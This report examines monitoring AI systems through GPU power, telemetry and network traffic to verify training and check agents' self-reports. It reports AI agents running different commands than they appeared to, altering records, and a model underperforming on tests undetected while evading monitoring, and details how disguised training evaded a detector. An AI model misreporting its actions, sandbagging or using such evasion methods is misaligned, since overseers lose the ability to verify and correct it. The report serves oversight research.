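# Monitoring AI systems through power, network traffic and chip telemetry

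## What can be observed from outside an AI model

Monitoring an AI system through physical signals means inferring what its computer chips are doing from measurable by-products of the computation: the electric current the chips draw, the heat they give off, the time each operation takes and the data they send over cables. A side channel is a by-product that reveals something about the computation without being one of its intended outputs. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which large AI models need in great numbers. Companies that run AI agents could use these measurements to check on agents whose reports about themselves may be unreliable. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to confirm that the other side was complying. The verifier is whoever reads the signals to check on the hardware, and the operator is whoever owns or runs the hardware.

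The chips do two main kinds of work. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the model with fixed weights to produce outputs. Physical signals distinguish the two fairly well, at least when nobody is trying to disguise one as the other.

These measurements reveal much less about what the computation is for, which is usually what people care about most. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and the chip multiplies the same kinds of matrices whether a token belongs to a recipe or to a plan for a cyberattack. Harmful inference can therefore look like ordinary inference on a power meter. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the same point about training, saying that a beneficial run and a criminal one show "no easily-observable difference" because they need the same hardware and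 differ at most in code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a problem that no sensor can solve. Even if a verifier confirms that a training run used fewer than some number of operations, someone still has to show that a limit on operations addresses the danger that prompted the rule.

External measurements can sometimes reveal the text a model is processing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The route through the hardware depends on the content, so a fine enough measurement can reveal some of that content. A power reading taken once a second averages over far too many tokens to do this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead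 Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists its monitor's lack of access to weights, training data and user text as an advantage, because operators and their customers have legal and commercial reasons to refuse a monitor with such access.

### What a model receives and what its chips give off

A language model works only from its weights and its context. The context contains the instructions, the conversation so far, the text the model has already written and, if it is an agent, the results of its tool calls. A tool call is a request for an outside program to do something, such as run a command or fetch a web page.

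A model's context does not show how fast the model runs or how long it has been answering, as Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*. The model may have learned how long tasks take people, and a developer may put the current time into its context. But the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a network service or 20 seconds on a consumer card, and the context would look identical. Garikaparthi asked models how long they would need for 68 tasks, and the median estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 was about six times the true duration. When asked afterwards how long tasks had taken, the older GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, and newer ones may be more accurate, but their answers would still be guesses. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models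 and found that agents deciding whether to call a tool often failed to account for the time that had passed between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes an indirect method, in which a model that knew its own generation speed could estimate elapsed time by counting the tokens it had written.

While a model generates text, its chips draw more current when they do more work, because transistors use more power when switching than when idle. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which temperature sensors register after a delay and with the fluctuations smoothed out. Large models run on many chips at once, so data moves between machines inside the cluster (east-west traffic), while prompts, answers and tool calls enter and leave it (north-south traffic). None of these measurements appear in the model's context unless a person or tool adds them.

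Telemetry is the data a chip reports about itself, such as its power, temperature and memory use. On Nvidia's GPUs, software reads it through a library called NVML. An outside sensor may measure the same current as the chip, but telemetry reaches the verifier through software, and whoever controls that software can alter it.

### Why overseers look beyond the text

Most oversight of AI agents relies on the model's answers, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and logs of the commands it ran, all of which the monitored system itself helps produce.

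The chain of thought has been among the most useful things to observe, but it is becoming less useful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring it: the model must need written reasoning for complex work; the reasoning must be readable; it must match the model's actual computation; the monitor must catch what is harmful in it; and reading it must add something to watching the model's actions alone. They find that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty with such monitoring in their newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring,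 it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, the company concluded that it needs auditing methods beyond the chain of thought, which could include physical signals and much else.

Logs can also be misleading. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had at some point run a different command from the one they appeared to run, always on a small scale. In simulations, Anthropic has documented agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

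A result by Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes precise how much an additional signal can help. Suppose an evaluator watches a system through several channels, and the system can make one of them, channel *j*, show whatever it likes. Write *s* ≡<sub>U</sub> *s′* when every channel outside the system's control gives the same reading in situation *s* as in situation *s′*, and *s* ≡<sub>j</sub> *s′* when channel *j* would truthfully do so. Then the system can pass off *s* as *s′* exactly when

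*s* ≡<sub>U</sub> *s′* and *s* ≢<sub>j</sub> *s′*.

A model can use its words to hide only what all the other monitoring channels miss. Suppose a model controls its chain of thought while a power meter measures its electricity use. If the model writes code and then claims to have been idle, the readings will show that the claim is false. But they won't reveal that it wrote malicious code and described it as harmless code of the same length, because the meter gives the same reading for both.

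The proof assumes that the evaluator compares the channels and that the uncontrolled channels keep giving accurate readings whatever the system does. Physical signals only partly meet the second assumption.

### Reading, changing and inferring

The statement that a model "cannot observe or spoof" its own power draw combines three claims: that the model cannot read the signal, that it cannot change the signal, and that it cannot infer that someone else is reading it. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

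An agent that can run commands on the machine that holds the GPU could read the GPU's power draw with nvidia-smi, a standard Nvidia command, and the number would enter its context as the result of a tool call. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected some of its power traces of working language models this way, polling the command about ten times a second. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), the NVML power reading, which nvidia-smi reports, is an average over one second, too slow to resolve short bursts of work that an outside probe can pick up. The agent also couldn't learn from it who else was taking readings. Many agents can't take the reading at all, because their commands run on a different machine from the model.

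A model can change its power signal without access to the power readings. Wang and colleagues found that when a server holds a fixed number of requests in progress, its power rises and falls with a period close to the average time per request, which depends largely on output length. A model that writes longer answers therefore changes the timing of these swings, whether or not it has any information about the effect. On a busy server, many users' requests share the chip, so any one answer has less effect. Making the signal imitate a chosen false activity would be much harder, because the model would need information about what the imitation should look like and, in practice, access to the power readings to check how closely it matched.

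The claim about inferring fails differently because a model can conclude that it is being observed without access to any instrument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning turns from the task to the grading, reward or monitoring it expects. Gizmodo quotes a finding from the same document that just telling the model about a chain-of-thought monitor can lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Both findings concern monitors that read text, but a model could reason the same way about a power meter, and it could have learned about power monitoring from published papers.

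A model may be unable to see a meter but still be able to disturb its readings slightly and be aware that it might be there. Anyone making a safety argument that relies on a physical signal therefore has to specify whether it requires that the model cannot see the meter, cannot steer its readings, or does not suspect that it is there. To catch a model that misreports how much work it did, it may be enough that the model cannot steer the readings. A test of how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved requires that the model not suspect the meter is there, which is the hardest of the three conditions to ensure.

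### Who might be hiding something

People as well as models can have something to hide, and Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two such people. A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider might present training as some other kind of work. This customer controls the programs that run, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) or the hardware. An operator who hides training from an outside regulator controls the whole software stack and decides what runs when.

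| Party | Chip telemetry | Verifier's own power sensor | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Shifts readings through the amount it writes; could forge them only after gaining control of the host | Shifts readings the same way; has no route to the sensor | Shapes what its answers and tool calls send |
| A customer renting chips | Shapes the work behind the readings; the provider's system collects them | Shapes the work behind the readings | Shapes what its programs send between rented machines |
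| The operator | Can forge or replay readings | Shapes the work behind the readings; could tamper with the sensor physically | Controls cabling and routing |

How far an instrument can be trusted depends on which of these rows applies. If a company suspects only its own model, the company is both operator and verifier, and ordinary telemetry may be enough, provided that the company collects the readings somewhere the model cannot write. If a government suspects the company, those readings are weak evidence because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could report values that nobody measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs. If the verifier owns the probe, the operator can mislead the verifier only by changing the real workload, which reduces throughput or learning, or by interfering with the device, so the probe needs its own physical protection.

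Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, are harder to classify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, group them with on-chip mechanisms because both require trusting hardware the operator controls, and they prefer analog sensors for that reason. Baker and colleagues treat taps as separate devices that both sides could vet. The disagreement is mostly about who builds and guards the tap.

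An AI system can acquire more of the powers described in the table's rows. An agent with permission to launch jobs on rented chips can do what a customer can, and an agent that administers the cluster can do almost everything the operator can.

### One training step and one inference step

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight contributed to the error. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

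The arithmetic of a single layer shows why the phases differ in cost. Let *X* hold the layer's inputs, one row per token, and let *W* be its weights. The forward pass computes one matrix product:

*Y* = *XW*.

The backward pass starts from *G*, the rate at which the error changes with each entry of *Y*, and needs two products. One passes the error signal back to the layer before, and the other says how to adjust the weights:

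∂*L*/∂*X* = *GW*<sup>T</sup> and ∂*L*/∂*W* = *X*<sup>T</sup>*G*,

where *L* is the error. With *b* tokens and a weight matrix of *m* by *n*, each of the three products takes *b* × *m* × *n* multiplications. The backward pass thus costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and the two together cost three times as much as the forward pass alone. In their measured traces, Wang and colleagues found the forward pass to be a short interval of high power and the backward pass a longer one with more variation.

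The optimizer update does little arithmetic on each number it handles. It mostly moves weights and gradients (the adjustments from the backward pass) in and out of memory, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit how fast it runs. The chip's power dips during the update, and they found this dip to be the most distinctive sign of training. A run may pass several small batches forward and backward before each update, which spaces the dips further apart. When the run pauses to save a copy of the model, power falls nearly to the level of an idle but active GPU.

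Training on many chips makes the pattern larger. The chips compute their gradients separately, then wait while they exchange and combine them, so power draw rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. Each exchange also produces a burst of traffic between servers. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows the resulting square wave in the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model.

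Inference begins with prefill, a brief phase of heavy arithmetic and high power in which the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the next phase, decode, the chip generates one token per step for each conversation in progress. Each step requires reading the model's weights and the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so decode draws less power and lasts longer than prefill. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the chips have no gradients to exchange. Wang and colleagues observed that power during continuous serving rises and falls as the work shifts between prefill and decode, without the large, regular drops that occur when a model is saved during training.

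Energy use alone is hard to turn into a test that separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, and that no disguise can remove the difference. This is right as a count of operations, but the energy used per token varies widely. Wang and colleagues found that inference used 17 to 72 times less energy per generated token when a server handled 256 requests at once instead of one. A verifier who does not know how many tokens the chip processed, or how the server grouped them, cannot tell a factor of three from ordinary variation. Total power is also limited as evidence, because once a GPU reaches its power limit, extra work lengthens the running time instead of raising the power. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the sequence and timing of the phases.

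Timing can also mislead, because inference sometimes has a regular cycle too. Kimpson and colleagues look for training's cycle, about once a second, in the power draw of a whole facility. Their simulated inference has no such cycle because requests arrive at random and the mix changes at every step. Wang and colleagues' serving runs, however, did repeat regularly when the number of requests in progress stayed fixed and the answers were of similar length. Public chatbots rarely meet these conditions, but a batch job that runs one kind of request all night might. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge more generally that other loads with a similar cycle will also set off their meter, because it detects a periodic schedule.

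### Origins

Monitoring devices from outside predates concern about large AI models. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, started a programme called *Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security* for small embedded devices, which often cannot run their own security software. It sought to match a device's electromagnetic, acoustic, power and thermal emissions to the software running on it, down to the function or even the instruction. Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) reported that DARPA wanted the monitor to operate separately from the device. The programme's head, Angelos Keromytis, explained that malware could not reach through the air to affect the monitor, according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016), which gives the budget as $36 million. The next application was detecting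 hidden cryptocurrency mining, in which intruders use other people's processors to earn money. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues detected mining from processors' performance counters. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could evade detection by holding back their work, but would earn less. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2023 system, MagTracer, that detected mining on GPUs from magnetic leakage. Also in 2023, Shavit brought hardware monitoring to AI governance with a proposal modelled on the inspection of nuclear facilities. The chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would later check the snapshots against the developer's records of each training run. The proposal did not rely on power or emissions.

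## Reading the chip's own counters

Shavit's snapshots of a model's weights would require new features in the chip's built-in software, but Nvidia's GPUs already provide telemetry readings that a program can poll once a second without noticeably slowing the chip. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a detector that uses only these readings to decide whether a GPU is training a model. They presented it at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and also spent five rounds trying to defeat it. The detector does very well on ordinary training and on disguises for which it has examples, but worse on new disguises, especially when their designers had studied an earlier version of the detector.

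### From nine counters to a decision

The nine readings are how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data leaves and enters the GPU over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them through NVML. Software then cuts each series of readings into overlapping windows. In the main experiments, each window lasts 30 seconds and a new one starts every 15 seconds.

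Raw windows are hard to compare, because a window can begin at any point in a training step. Rahman and Tajdari therefore summarise each one in 166 numbers, called features. Thirteen ordinary statistics for each of the nine counters, such as the mean, the maximum and several measures of spread, make up 117 of them. Another 15 measure whether a counter repeats itself. If a window contains the readings *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, with mean *x̄*, the autocorrelation at a lag of *k* seconds is

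*r*<sub>k</sub> = Σ(*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)(*x*<sub>t+k</sub> − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)²,

where the upper sum runs over every pair of readings *k* seconds apart. The value is high when such readings rise and fall together, and near zero when they are unrelated. The detector uses it for processor use, power and memory, at lags of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The remaining 34 features describe, among other things, how steadily memory use climbs, how soon it levels off after a program starts, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

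One reading per second cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, and many training steps are faster than that. Averaging will often hide the dip during the optimizer update. The detector probably relies on slower patterns, such as long steps, pauses to save the model, and memory filling up at the start.

A random forest of 400 decision trees turns the features into a decision. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the autocorrelation of power at five seconds is above 0.4, and is built from a different random sample of the examples. Together the trees give a probability that the chip is training. A regulator looking for hidden training could act on a fairly low probability, while a cloud provider that didn't want to trouble honest customers could wait for a higher one. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed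 weights, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, about eight points below the forest. Much of the useful information therefore lies in combinations of features.

The version meant for deployment uses two forests in sequence. The first classifies the work as machine learning or not. It uses every feature, because a large model's memory use and sustained heavy load help distinguish it from, say, video rendering. If the work is machine learning, the second forest classifies it as training or inference using only the shape and timing of the readings, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed.

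Suppose a large GPU alternates between 300 and 600 watts while training, and a smaller one alternates between 150 and 300 watts on the same schedule. The larger GPU's average power is twice as high, but for both, the standard deviation is one third of the mean and the autocorrelations are identical. A forest trained on the averages might learn a rule such as "above 400 watts means training". That rule would fail on the smaller chip, and an evader could avoid it by changing the power level.

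Dropping the levels protects only the second forest's decision, because the first forest still depends on them. If the first forest mistakes training for something other than machine learning, that training never reaches the second. Rahman and Tajdari tested two families of disguise, in which training imitated other software or alternated with it. Their earliest detector, which was built without disguised examples, caught between 18% and 36% of the disguised training. Later versions caught at least 99%, even when their examples didn't include the family being tested.

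### Accuracy, and transfer to new chips

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither (scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering or an idle chip). The training runs included small image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights, and 421 of them were disguised. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, whereas a large company's training run can last months.

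The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. When it reported training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but most of the runs in the data were training, and this figure would fall wherever training is rarer. Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from one run on the same side when they divided the data into examples and test cases. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so testing the detector on one after it had learned from the other would have made the test too easy.

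Rahman and Tajdari present 98.2% as their result for undisguised work, but they calculated it from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include nearly all the disguised ones. When the detector classified a disguised run, its examples could include other runs with the same disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the average for disguises new to the detector, but the correct figure for those is 95.2% or 92.2%, depending on which attacks one counts.

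The detector also transferred well to chips it had no data from. Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, built the detector from the other eight, and tested it on the one left out. It scored 100% on eight of the nine. On the B200 it scored 99.8% according to their results table, or 99.4% according to their text. This required varied examples. Detectors built from a single data-centre GPU stayed above 90% on other data-centre GPUs, but those built from a consumer GPU often scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on data-centre hardware.

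These transfer scores are higher than some of the scores for detectors built and tested on one GPU model. On the laptop chip, for instance, a detector built from the chip's own data scored 95.1%, while one built from the other eight chips' data scored 100%. The most likely explanation is that many of the same programs ran on several chips, so the detector was tested on new hardware that was often running programs from its training data. For most of the chips left out, that data also included a similar chip, such as the H100 for the H200. A test on unfamiliar work better reflects what a regulator would face. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised workload at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

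### Why a single threshold fails

A simpler approach would be to set a limit on one physical quantity, such as arithmetic intensity, but that measure does not cleanly separate training from other work. Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It is high during training because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token in a large batch. But when Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, 101 of them (35%) fell within the range that training occupied.

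The matrix products in a single layer show why. With *b* tokens and a weight matrix of *m* by *n*, the forward pass *Y* = *XW* takes about 2*bmn* operations, counting additions as well as multiplications. It reads *bm* inputs and *mn* weights, and writes *bn* outputs. If each number occupies *s* bytes and crosses the memory connection once, the arithmetic intensity is

*I* = 2*bmn* / [*s*(*bm* + *mn* + *bn*)].

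The backward pass computes *GW*<sup>T</sup> and *X*<sup>T</sup>*G*. Each product involves matrices of the same three sizes as the forward product, in different roles, so it takes the same number of operations and moves the same number of bytes. Training therefore does three times the arithmetic and three times the memory traffic of the forward pass alone, at the same arithmetic intensity.

Any program that runs a forward pass over a large batch will look like training by this measure, and so will prefill. If *m* and *n* are both 4,096 and each number takes two bytes, then 4,096 tokens give about 1,365 operations per byte, whether they come from a prompt or from training text. Decode for a single conversation gives about one operation per byte. In the measurements, prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while memory speed still limited decode. Image classifiers also fell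 in the training range when they processed many pictures at once.

Rahman and Tajdari chose these set-ups to probe difficult cases, so the 35% figure does not estimate how often everyday inference would cross the threshold. The overlap is still too large for arithmetic intensity to work as a test on its own, which is why they added features that depend on time.

### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing detector, and then rebuilt the detector with the new examples. To estimate how well it would catch unfamiliar disguises, they also rebuilt it repeatedly, each time leaving out one of the twenty families of disguises and testing it on that family. The ranges below run from the family or version the detector caught least often to the one it caught most often.

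| Round | Type of disguise | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after rebuilding, with that family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Methods that use several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
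| 5 | Disguises designed with access to the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise 100% of the time in every round. These scores provide little evidence of how well it would catch new disguises. Ten of the twenty families contained only one version of the disguise, so a test on a familiar family often meant recognising another run of the same program, which a random forest with 400 trees of unlimited depth does very well. In the fifth round, the detector caught the hardest family 100% of the time with examples and 42.6% of the time without them.

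That family used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training two small matrices beside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, adapters of rank 16 contain 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. The optimizer update is therefore small, and the evader also ran inference around it. Gargiulo and Kulp, who used a probe outside the chip, likewise found that new disguises were harder for their detector than new models, and that diluted LoRA was the hardest.

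Across the eighteen families whose designers had no access to the detector, the detection rate averaged 95.2% when each family was left out. Adding the two families from the fifth round lowers the average to 92.2%. Both averages weight every family equally, and nine of the twenty scored 100%. Someone hiding training would look for the families with the lowest detection rates. Five families fell below 90%, and the worst result outside the fifth round was 59.1%, for training that kept the chip lightly loaded, a disguise that wastes much of the hardware's capacity.

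Leaving a family out of the training examples does not make it entirely new to the detector. Some features were added because an earlier disguise succeeded, and they remain when the examples that inspired them are removed. After an evader defeated a previous version by reserving memory in advance, for example, Rahman and Tajdari added measures of how memory use levels off. Several families are also closely related, particularly the four that use more than one GPU. The existing detector caught between 71% and 100% of these when it first encountered them, and 99.6–100% later, when its training examples included related families. The first result is probably a better guide to how it would handle a real surprise.

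Multi-GPU training may still be harder to hide, since the chips have to exchange gradients and wait for one another. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their success to traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the detector can only have picked up indirect effects, such as pauses in processor use or changes in power. Measuring the traffic directly might work better.

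How worrying the fifth round is depends on who would have access to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari regard it as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the software. That seems right for a cloud provider checking its customers. Under an agreement between rival governments, however, each side would probably want to inspect the detector before accepting its results, and the agreement would give it that access. The relevant score would then be worse than 42.6%, because that figure comes from a newer detector that the fifth-round evaders had not seen. They had studied the fourth-round detector, which caught their best disguise only 6% of the time. A verifier could respond by rebuilding the detector often and keeping the newest version private for a while, though the other side would then trust it somewhat less.

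### The energy argument

Training uses three times as much energy per token as inference, and no disguise can remove that difference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features.

But the threefold difference does not fix the total when a chip does both training and inference. Suppose that inference uses an amount of energy *e* per token, that training uses 3*e*, and that a fraction *f* of the *N* tokens belong to training. The total is

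*E* = (1 − *f*)*Ne* + 3*fNe* = *Ne*(1 + 2*f*).

If a tenth of the tokens are for training, the chip uses 20% more energy than it would for inference alone. To notice this, a verifier would need to know *N*, which no NVML counter provides, and to know *e* to better than 20%. More generally, if inference alone might use up to a fraction *δ* more energy than expected, training can make up as much as *δ*/2 of the tokens without the total looking wrong.

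LoRA weakens the argument further. Because the original weights stay fixed, the chip can skip *X*<sup>T</sup>*G*, the product used to adjust them, and compute an equivalent only for the small adapters. Training then takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass instead of three times, and the excess for the same mixture falls to roughly 10%.

In practice *e* is very uncertain. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared training and inference runs on Nvidia's A100 and found that runs of nearly equal length differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU. The difference came from how much work each part of the chip did, which can't be inferred from running time. An operation on the chip's general-purpose units uses about 18 times as much energy as one on its matrix units. At small batch sizes the matrix units also fill up with zeros, and this wasted work and the data movement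 it causes accounted for up to a fifth of the energy that depends on activity.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy of individual operations, also on an A100, using NVML's energy counter. Energy per operation varied about 25-fold. Most of this range came from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic uses far less energy than 32-bit. But even among 16-bit operations, the energy varied twofold, mainly with the values being multiplied. They conclude that total energy alone constrains hidden computation only weakly.

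The energy comparison also depends on which tokens one counts. The factor of three compares training with prefill, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* that the total energy of inference rises in proportion to the length of the output. On a lightly loaded server, producing a token during decode can easily use more energy than processing a token in training.

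The detector relies less on energy than the argument suggests. The second forest leaves out levels such as average power, and energy over a window of fixed length is average power multiplied by time. Rahman and Tajdari added cumulative energy to their features in the third round, but by their own description, the detector relies on shape and timing to separate training from inference.

The argument works better as a claim that evasion is expensive. In the example above, training takes a tenth of the tokens, and each training token takes about three times as long to process as an inference token. Training therefore gets a quarter of the chip's time, and the hidden run needs about four times as many chips or four times as long. Rahman and Tajdari think such losses would make evasion uneconomic for the largest models. They may well be right about an evader who has to invent the surrounding inference.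 But a company with millions of users has to run that inference anyway. Its extra expense comes mainly from splitting the training into small pieces, and the three-to-one ratio doesn't measure that expense.

### Checking reported power at the wall

All of this assumes that the power reading is accurate. Rahman and Tajdari checked it by connecting a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, to a household smart plug that recorded the whole machine's consumption. Over 49 workloads they collected 13,571 pairs of readings, usually less than a tenth of a second apart. For the 13 undisguised workloads, the best straight line was

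wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts.

Each extra watt the GPU reported went with about one extra watt at the wall, and the constant covers the power used by the rest of the computer. The fit is loose, with a typical error of 38 watts. The slope should be slightly above one because a power supply wastes some of the electricity it draws, but noise in the readings may have lowered it. The check shows that NVML tracks real consumption on this machine, but it could not detect a small misstatement.

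Its most useful result, an accidental one, was that several of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which widened the gap between wall power and reported GPU power. The gap was 68–80 watts for ordinary machine learning and scientific computing, and 180–230 watts for these disguises. The GPU's counters don't record that extra work, but a verifier with both readings could have noticed it without knowing anything about the disguise. An evader who expected a wall meter would presumably write more efficient code.

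### Fewer examples or more detailed counters

A detector built from examples of disguises will always lag behind the people who invent new ones. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes a verifier that needs no such examples. It learns the power readings of only one kind of training, in this case Llama models on a single GPU, and measures how far a new recording lies from that reference. Training runs of Alibaba's Qwen models fell close to the reference even though the verifier had no Qwen data. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, lay further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary.

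This design suits a different task from Rahman and Tajdari's. A close match supports an operator's declaration that a cluster is training a language model. But if the operator is hiding training, any disguise that moves the readings away from the reference makes the verifier less likely to recognise the training. Even honest training can fail to match the reference, as ResNet-50's did. The result is useful evidence that the timing of language-model training carries over between model families, but it does not address evasion.

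*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) collects much more detailed readings with Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool that programmers normally use to find out why their code is slow. The tool records the arithmetic and memory traffic of each kernel, one of the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. *Wave* then works out what size of model could have produced these records. A customer could use it to check that a cloud provider was running a model as large as advertised, and a regulator could check that a model stayed below a size limit.

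These checks look for a model that would break the claimed limit and still fit the counters. If the claim is true, they should find none. The code, in sept-usc's *Wave* repository on GitHub, includes tests with claims set 25% above and 25% below a model's true size. It also tests for an evader who splits layers into smaller multiplications to make the model look smaller. NVML's once-a-second averages could not support this method because they combine thousands of kernels in a single number.

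Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters, but that the profiling adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That is too slow for continuous profiling of a busy data centre. Short checks at unpredictable times might be practical, since *Wave*'s test for a minimum model size needs only two generated tokens, but they would work only if the operator could not switch to a permitted model whenever the profiler started. The accuracy figures don't show whether *Wave* or the NVML detector is better, because *Wave* distinguishes kinds of inference, while the NVML detector distinguishes inference from training.

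### Where the tests stop

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in one server, while the training runs that governments would most want to detect use thousands, spread over many servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because the machines have to communicate so much. This is plausible, because a large cluster's power rises and falls strongly with each exchange of gradients, but they did not test it. They also did not test how well a disguise would work when an operator can divide the work among thousands of chips.

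All the hardware came from Nvidia and dates from 2020 or later. AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have different counters, so each would need new examples and perhaps new features. The results also depend on the readings being genuine, which would require the three hardware safeguards against forgery that Rahman and Tajdari set out as conditions.

The evaders worked only in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Custom kernels give finer control over when the chip computes and when it moves data. Large AI developers employ people who write them, so the tests probably understate what a determined company could manage. The company might gain little from the extra control, since reshaping the chip's activity can slow training, but nobody has measured this.

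The undisguised examples also don't include a server that answers many users at once, which is how companies run chatbots and one of the main uses of large GPU fleets. Such a server's load changes from moment to moment as requests arrive, which might make it easier to distinguish from training than the repetitive inference in the tests. But it might also produce patterns that are missing from the detector's examples, and the 3.06% false-positive rate does not cover them.

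## Measuring power outside the chip

A verifier who clamps a current probe around a GPU's power cable does not need to trust the operator's software, because the chip must draw its current through the cable regardless of its counter readings. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published a test of such a probe on Nvidia's H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. They needed only five seconds of recording to distinguish training from other work about as accurately as Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based detector.

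### A coil around the supply cable

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without touching the metal inside. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, and this induces a voltage in the coil:

*v*(*t*) = −*M* d*i*/d*t*,

where *i* is the current and *M* is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. Electronics in the probe add up this voltage over time to recover the current. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the coil around all the positive wires of the GPU's auxiliary power supply. Had they enclosed the return wires as well, the opposite currents would have cancelled out.

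The probe responds to current fluctuations between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, which is enough to tell one kind of work from another. A steady current induces no voltage in the probe, so measuring the GPU's average power or total energy use requires a different meter.

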